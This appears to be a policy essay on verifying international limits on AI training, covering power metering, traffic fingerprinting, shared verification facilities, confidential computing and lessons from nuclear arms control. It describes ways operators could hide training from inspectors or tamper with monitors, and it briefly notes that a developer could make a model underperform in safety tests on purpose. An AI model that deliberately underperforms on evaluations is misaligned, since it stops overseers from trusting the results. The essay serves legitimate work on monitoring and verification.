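EU rules require data-centre operators to report their energy and water use, but a clause the European Commission added in 2024 keeps all figures for individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed nearly identical wording. The Commission denied copying it word for word (The News, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*). In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to drop the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental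 footprint*).

People close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if it published each site's figures. Yet only 36% of eligible data centres had reported with the secrecy clause in place. Confidentiality evidently wasn't enough to make operators cooperate, though publication might have reduced reporting further.

A rival would learn little about how a laboratory trains its models from a yearly electricity total. Readings taken every second could show when a training run starts, stops or crashes. Sensors close to a chip can pick up even more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites earlier research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A meter for a whole building is much less precise, but an operator could still reasonably ask for limits on how often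 it takes readings.

Power readings are also weak evidence of how much computation an operator has run. The energy needed for each operation depends on the type of arithmetic and other settings that the operator controls, so the same energy use can cover very different amounts of work. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator could match the energy use inspectors expected and still hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity.

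If 41% of the invented data centre's capacity could also be hidden, the hidden work over 60 days would be about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the limit. Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the hidden share to about 6%, which would be below the limit, but only by giving inspectors much more information and letting them re-run the declared work. Publishing the meter readings alone would therefore do little to settle a dispute.

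Traffic volumes could help outsiders judge whether groups of chips were working together on one large model, but they could also show a rival how a laboratory organises its training. The contents of the traffic are much more sensitive because they may include customers' messages or a copy of the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording only digital fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a site. Inspectors could later demand the data behind a fingerprint and have a secure facility check it.

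### Workload records, code and weights

A workload record could be a single line stating that 4,000 chips trained a model for 60 days. Scher and Thiergart describe a far more detailed record that contains everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. A rival who obtained it could build the same model. Scher and Thiergart call it "highly private" and would let inspectors use it only inside a data centre that both sides trust, or under similar protection.

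But a one-line record would still leave much open to dispute. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they might perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a run that a developer reports as 10²⁵. The extra operations could be repeated calculations or hidden work, and inspectors would need the detailed record to find out which. The verification body could at least publish its rule for counting repeated operations, since doing so would harm no one.

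Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures where countries need AI verification, code and weights will be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. If they were published, outsiders with enough chips could check almost anything about a model. But few outsiders have the chips to repeat even part of a leading model's training, so the public would gain little beyond what a small expert panel could provide. An agreement wouldn't need to protect the weights that some developers already release, but it might still have to protect the code and data behind them.

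A training declaration is less sensitive because it need not explain how the developer trains the model. Its sensitivity depends partly on timing. Advance notice lets competitors see what is coming, but once the model is on sale, they learn little from a bare statement that a run took place. Between governments, advance notice may be the purpose of a declaration. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large runs to each other beforehand so that neither is taken by surprise. The two governments could still keep these declarations secret from everyone else.

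Some technical secrets also lose their value quickly. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that Chinese and open-weight models were around eight months behind the leading ones. A training method that rivals are likely to match within a year may not need ten years of protection, so a verification body could release some records after a delay.

### Safety test results

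In testing, the developer wants to protect the model and the tester wants to protect the questions. The body can publish the overall score without revealing either. The main exception to publication is detail about dangerous abilities, since an account of how a tester got a model to help design a weapon could show someone else how to do it.

A score is useful only if the test is good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* warned in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Scher and Thiergart add that a developer could make a model underperform on purpose. If outsiders see only a reassuring score, they can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak. They would also need an outline of what the testers tried and how much access the testers had.

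### Do rivals already know most of it?

IFP argues that AI companies could publish much more technical information without helping competitors. It thinks leading American and Chinese firms probably already understand the industry-level figures, such as how much models improve with more computing power. Companies used to publish such information, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it released details of how it built GPT-3.

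Daley warns, by contrast, that access which reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses. For example, records of when chips are available and when they break down may show how reliable a country's computing base is.

IFP and Daley are mostly discussing different data. IFP's claim covers the industry as a whole, makes an exception for recent breakthroughs, and concerns voluntary publication rather than giving records to a treaty body. For figures about individual companies, IFP argues instead that the public interest outweighs the commercial harm, which would give the Chinese government little reason to accept harm to its own firms. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them, so it evidently doesn't think rivals know everything about each other.

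The same reasoning could help with the disputed utilisation figure. Engineers at leading firms in both countries presumably know roughly what an ordinary site achieves, even if the theoretical best is still a research question. If the industry published a typical range, outsiders could better judge whether 40% or 50% was realistic, without any firm having to reveal its own figure.

### Tremors and training runs

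Seismic data is easy to share for reasons that mostly don't apply to AI. A recording made across a border can show where an explosion happened and roughly how strong it was, but it reveals almost nothing about the bomb's design. By contrast, the workload records held inside a data centre describe what its operator wants to protect. The closest AI equivalents of seismic signals are the buildings and cooling equipment visible to satellites, which is why Epoch AI can publish so much without the operators' permission.

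Even seismic data could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so checking a complete test ban required on-site inspections, but inspectors might also spy. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

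An AI agreement that relied only on data both sides were willing to publish could have a similar gap. It might limit how many large data centres a country built but do little to restrict what developers trained in them.

Kitov's search of the 2020 data showed that old seismic recordings become more useful as methods improve. Daley expects future tools to extract more from stored AI records too, but a rival that had kept copies could benefit. The body could reduce this risk by deleting detailed records after a few years, but doing so might also destroy evidence that would clear an operator accused later.

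Experiments could settle some of the disputed entries in the table. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. He wants AI specialists to run tests in much shorter cycles to find out what monitoring systems can detect and what they leak. They could give a skilled team three sets of actual power readings, taken every second, every hour and every day, and see how much it could work out about the model from each. If the hourly readings revealed almost nothing, operators would have a much weaker case for keeping them secret.

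## Can technical proofs replace disclosure?

The records that could best settle a dispute over a training run are also the ones operators most want to keep secret. Engineers and cryptographers have proposed confidentiality-preserving verification, in which an outsider confirms a claim about AI activity without seeing the data behind it. If it worked well enough, governments could convince each other that their claims are true without revealing their secrets.

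Supporters see technical proof as a substitute for the trust that rivals lack. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), considers checks built into hardware especially attractive where rivals can't agree on a third-party auditor. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without trusting each other. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that China cannot separate tests built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington is little reassured by safety pledges that outsiders can't verify. A proof that both governments could check for themselves would answer both complaints.

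### A shared data centre that returns only an answer

An inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, so inspectors need tools. The most complete scheme comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025. One version of it works like this:

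1. Both sides inspect the hardware in a data centre and keep monitoring it, so that nobody can add a hidden connection.
2. Simple devices on the network cables calculate a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data passing through. The code doesn't reveal the data, but changing the data even slightly would produce a different code. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the commitments. The operator sends the matching data, in encrypted form, to a separate data centre that the two sides built and guard together.
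4. Computers there recalculate the commitments to confirm that the operator has not swapped the data. They then test the data against the agreed rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building, for example a yes or a no.

In the other version, AI chips make the commitments themselves using confidential computing, a feature some leading chips already have. It prevents the computer's owner from accessing data while the chip works on it.

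This could settle the dispute over the data centre with the flat power load. The operator had declared 4,000 chips for training and 16,000 for processing archives. At 40% utilisation, it could have exceeded the limit only by spending about 5% of the archive chips' time on secret training. If the shared facility tested 60 equal pieces of the supposed archive work, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false piece would be

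1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The facility could also count the operations in the declared training run, so nobody would have to guess whether utilisation was 40% or 50%. The customers' archives would stay private. All this assumes that the devices recorded everything and that the test always recognises hidden training.

### What exists in late 2026

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might design and install the network devices within months, but that new mechanisms inside the chips would take years.

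The six-layers paper by Baker and colleagues, from the same month, lists problems that researchers have to solve first. They need a way to confirm from intercepted traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared work. They also need tests to detect code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial re-run. Experts consulted for the UN brief disagreed widely about hardware checks between rival states. The most optimistic thought tens of millions of dollars and two years would be enough to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic called the task a "total impossibility".

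The late 2026 work shows progress on parts of the problem. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot, run on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, that checks declared work by re-running it. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in their success. The article also describes a more adversarial project at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

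On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published the Safe AI Forum's paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They treat proof as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. This is a more modest claim than saying that proofs could replace disclosure.

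Confidential computing is the most developed technical option. An article in Lawfare argues that it is probably good enough to start with, and cites a pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that using it on AI chips to verify compliance with rules still requires research, and the UN brief expresses doubt that it would stop every government from stealing the data. A company that lets a friendly government test its model takes a much smaller risk than a government that lets a rival do so.

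In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a self-described non-expert writing as David (in Somerville) says the tools aren't ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

Some researchers want to start with the easier task of showing that chips only run finished models that the agreement permits. Lui (2026) warns against relying mainly on this approach in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. It could support a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allows training below a limit, like the one among the forty countries, would need the harder check of the training itself.

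### What the host and the inspector each need

Nuclear scientists have faced a similar problem. A country that promises to dismantle its warheads has to convince inspectors that the objects it takes apart are real warheads, without revealing how they work. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), an ideal test would clear every real warhead, flag every fake, and reveal nothing else about the object. The country and the inspectors have to rely on the same equipment, so the country has to be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that its readings are accurate.

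*ZKPs* (2020) describes an elegant attempt from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The host prepares two sealed films, each already exposed with a negative image of a warhead. Inspectors then put one film behind a warhead they accept as genuine and the other behind the object under test, and pass radiation through both. If the objects match, each positive image cancels the negative and leaves a plain grey film, which shows nothing of the design. A host with a fake could prepare one film to match it, but wouldn't know which film the inspectors would put behind which object. The trick would fail half the time, and the chance of getting away with it ten times in a row is

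0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000

The method works only if the comparison warhead is real. If both warheads are fakes, the test proves only that they are alike. The shared data centre has a similar weakness. Its computers can prove that the operator handed over the data behind a commitment, but someone has to inspect the cables to confirm that the devices were connected to all of them.

If a monitoring device is installed in a data centre, the operator will worry that it secretly copies model weights, and the inspector will worry that the operator has altered it to skip some of the traffic. Either side could add hidden functions if it builds the device or has unsupervised access to it.

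Modern chips make these fears hard to calm. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The two sides could destroy a random sample, but this works poorly when only a few chips have been altered. If one chip in a batch of 100 had a secret function, destroying ten for inspection would find it only 10% of the time.

Harack and colleagues therefore favour simple devices for the cables, which the two sides could make together in factories that use older technology. Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that doesn't require both sides to trust a processor. It copies the traffic with optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without computing anything. Its random numbers come from a "coin flip" that both sides contribute to and neither can control. It also needs a gateway to remove signals that an operator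 might hide in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would presumably take much longer to convince two intelligence services that nobody could tamper with the device.

Arms-control researchers are also developing ways to test finished equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes one. Fuzz testing means feeding a system many unusual inputs and watching for behaviour that its design doesn't explain.

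### Who may examine the tools

Harack and colleagues hope that mutual checking among competent rivals could settle who oversees the verifiers. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave open which organisation should do the checking, but the choice matters a great deal to everyone other than the two rivals.

Suppose the United States and China built the shared facility for the forty-country agreement. If it cleared an American data centre, the other 38 governments would have good reason to believe the result, because China had the skill and the motive to find any rigging. They would have much less reason to believe a result if the two powers used the facility to accuse a third country, or if both powers wanted to ignore a rule that restrained them. For those cases, the 38 governments would need their own right to examine the devices and submit tests. Some would have to rely on outside scientists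 to exercise that right.

Scientists can examine the design of a verification tool without seeing anyone's secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest developing the tools in open projects, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Some of the necessary material is already public. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip and refers readers to recordings on the website Hugging Face. These recordings include training hidden within declared work for users, so another laboratory can test whether its own method would find it.

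This openness is risky because research on verification could guide people who want to evade it, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the infrastructure open and the content of the tests secret. But a secret test could be used for spying, since a program presented as a test of a model's dangerous abilities might be written to extract something else. Harack and colleagues call for methods to show that a secret test does only what its owner claims, and accept that these methods may never be perfect.

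Even with a fully open design, outside scientists could not repeat a particular check. They could confirm that the published design was sound, but not that the device in a given rack matched it or that the facility had tested the data properly. NORSAR could reanalyse the Lop Nur signal in its own laboratory and publicly disagree with Washington, but under the Oxford scheme a laboratory like it would see only a yes-or-no result.

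The verification body could narrow this gap by publishing the commitments as the devices produce them. Because a well-designed commitment reveals nothing about the data, the body could give every government and university a copy. If someone later disputed the result, a second facility run by different governments could test the same data, and anyone could confirm that the operator had not changed it. The operator would have to store the data for longer and allow the second test, and each extra facility would be another place the data could leak from.

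### Answering a "no"

Iran could not study the documents used against it, whereas a state that the facility accuses can study the disputed data, because they are its own. But if the facility's only answer is "no", the state can't tell which piece of work failed or which rule it is accused of breaking. If the test was secret, the state can't show that the test was flawed. To prove its innocence in public, it might have to reveal the records that the scheme was supposed to protect.

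Some accusations will be wrong. Re-running AI work often gives slightly different numbers each time, so a test has to allow for small mismatches and will sometimes misjudge them. If each test wrongly failed honest work 0.1% of the time, and the facility ran 60 tests at each of 100 sites, then even with no cheating it would produce about

60 × 100 × 0.001 = 6 false alarms

A council that treated every "no" as a violation would soon accuse an innocent member. Harack and colleagues ask whether automated checks would be enough or whether people should step in when the result is ambiguous. Judging by these numbers, people would probably have to step in. The facility could tell the accused state in private which piece of work had failed and why, and a joint team could then examine that piece inside the building. The state could still publish its own records if it thought they would prove its innocence.

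The facility could also release a rounded count of operations instead of only a yes or no. This would show the council how far an operator had exceeded the limit while revealing almost nothing about the model to a rival.

Outsiders may still not believe the result. Better sensors did little to persuade the suspicious reader in the earlier example, who thought the body might make an accusation whatever the data showed. A cryptographic check is in effect a better sensor, so it will persuade this reader only if it also makes rigging seem less likely.

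A technical proof might replace disclosure for an expert who has studied the device. Most people can't judge a cryptographic proof, so they would have to trust engineers instead of inspectors. A government that dislikes the result for political reasons could call the device rigged as easily as others have called documents forged.

### Sites that nobody declared

The scheme can show what happened at a data centre where the devices are installed, but it provides no information about data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

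Baker and colleagues reason that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the method least likely to fail. Suppose proofs caught 95% of violations at declared sites, while satellites and spies found only 30% of hidden sites. A government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of being caught, even if the proofs improved from 95% to 99.9%. The proofs would still be useful, because the government would have to pay for a secret data centre instead of using one it already had.

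It is hard to say how realistic 30% is. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of how well satellites find data centres on a single analysis, and they note that researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment. Harack and colleagues make the cautious assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, the sites that satellites tend to miss will matter too.

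Harack and colleagues want governments to track AI chips more closely and use their own intelligence to check that declarations are complete. If a country had bought 50,000 chips and declared 45,000, its rivals would know to look for 5,000 chips, but not where. Evidence of a hidden site would then come mainly from spies, intercepted messages and satellite pictures, and the accuser would refuse to publish some of it. This could lead to the same kind of disputes over secret evidence that the nuclear agency has had with Iran. An innocent country would also struggle to clear itself, because no cryptographic method can prove that it has no undeclared data centre.

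### What nuclear verification suggests

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear-policy specialists Panda and James McKeon (2026) accept that technical limits have constrained nuclear verification, but argue that the main obstacles have been political, both at home and abroad. They expect the same for AI.

They also complain that AI researchers confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programmes with arms-control treaties, under which countries check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated. The difference affects how much depends on a yes-or-no answer. Two rivals with a shared facility could each combine its answer with their own intelligence and decide privately what to believe. If an international body reported the same answer as an official finding, dozens of governments would have to act on it, most with nothing to compare it with. Harack and colleagues' scheme seems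 better suited to the two rivals.

Dong, the optimist, concedes that it is naive to think verification can take politics out of technology, and expects governments to keep arguing about where the red lines are and where the test data come from. Dong also wants the checks to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Rivals would have to cooperate quite closely to design them, even though the proofs are meant to let them manage with less trust.

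Engineering still matters despite the politics. The INF negotiators could not have agreed on their factory scanner if nobody had known how to build one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that good preparation could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, and recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Panda and McKeon likewise advise doing the technical work before a political opportunity appears. They also value verification because a government that is unsure what its rival can do tends to prepare for the worst, at great expense. By that standard, even an imperfect check could be worth having.

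*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists verification technology among the subjects on which rivals could do research together. A nuclear precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The United States and China could try something similar with a model that neither considers valuable. Each could install verification devices in one of the other's data centres and then try to cheat, while scientists from other countries watched and published what they found. Outsiders would then know, before anyone used the devices to accuse a government, how often they had failed in the test.
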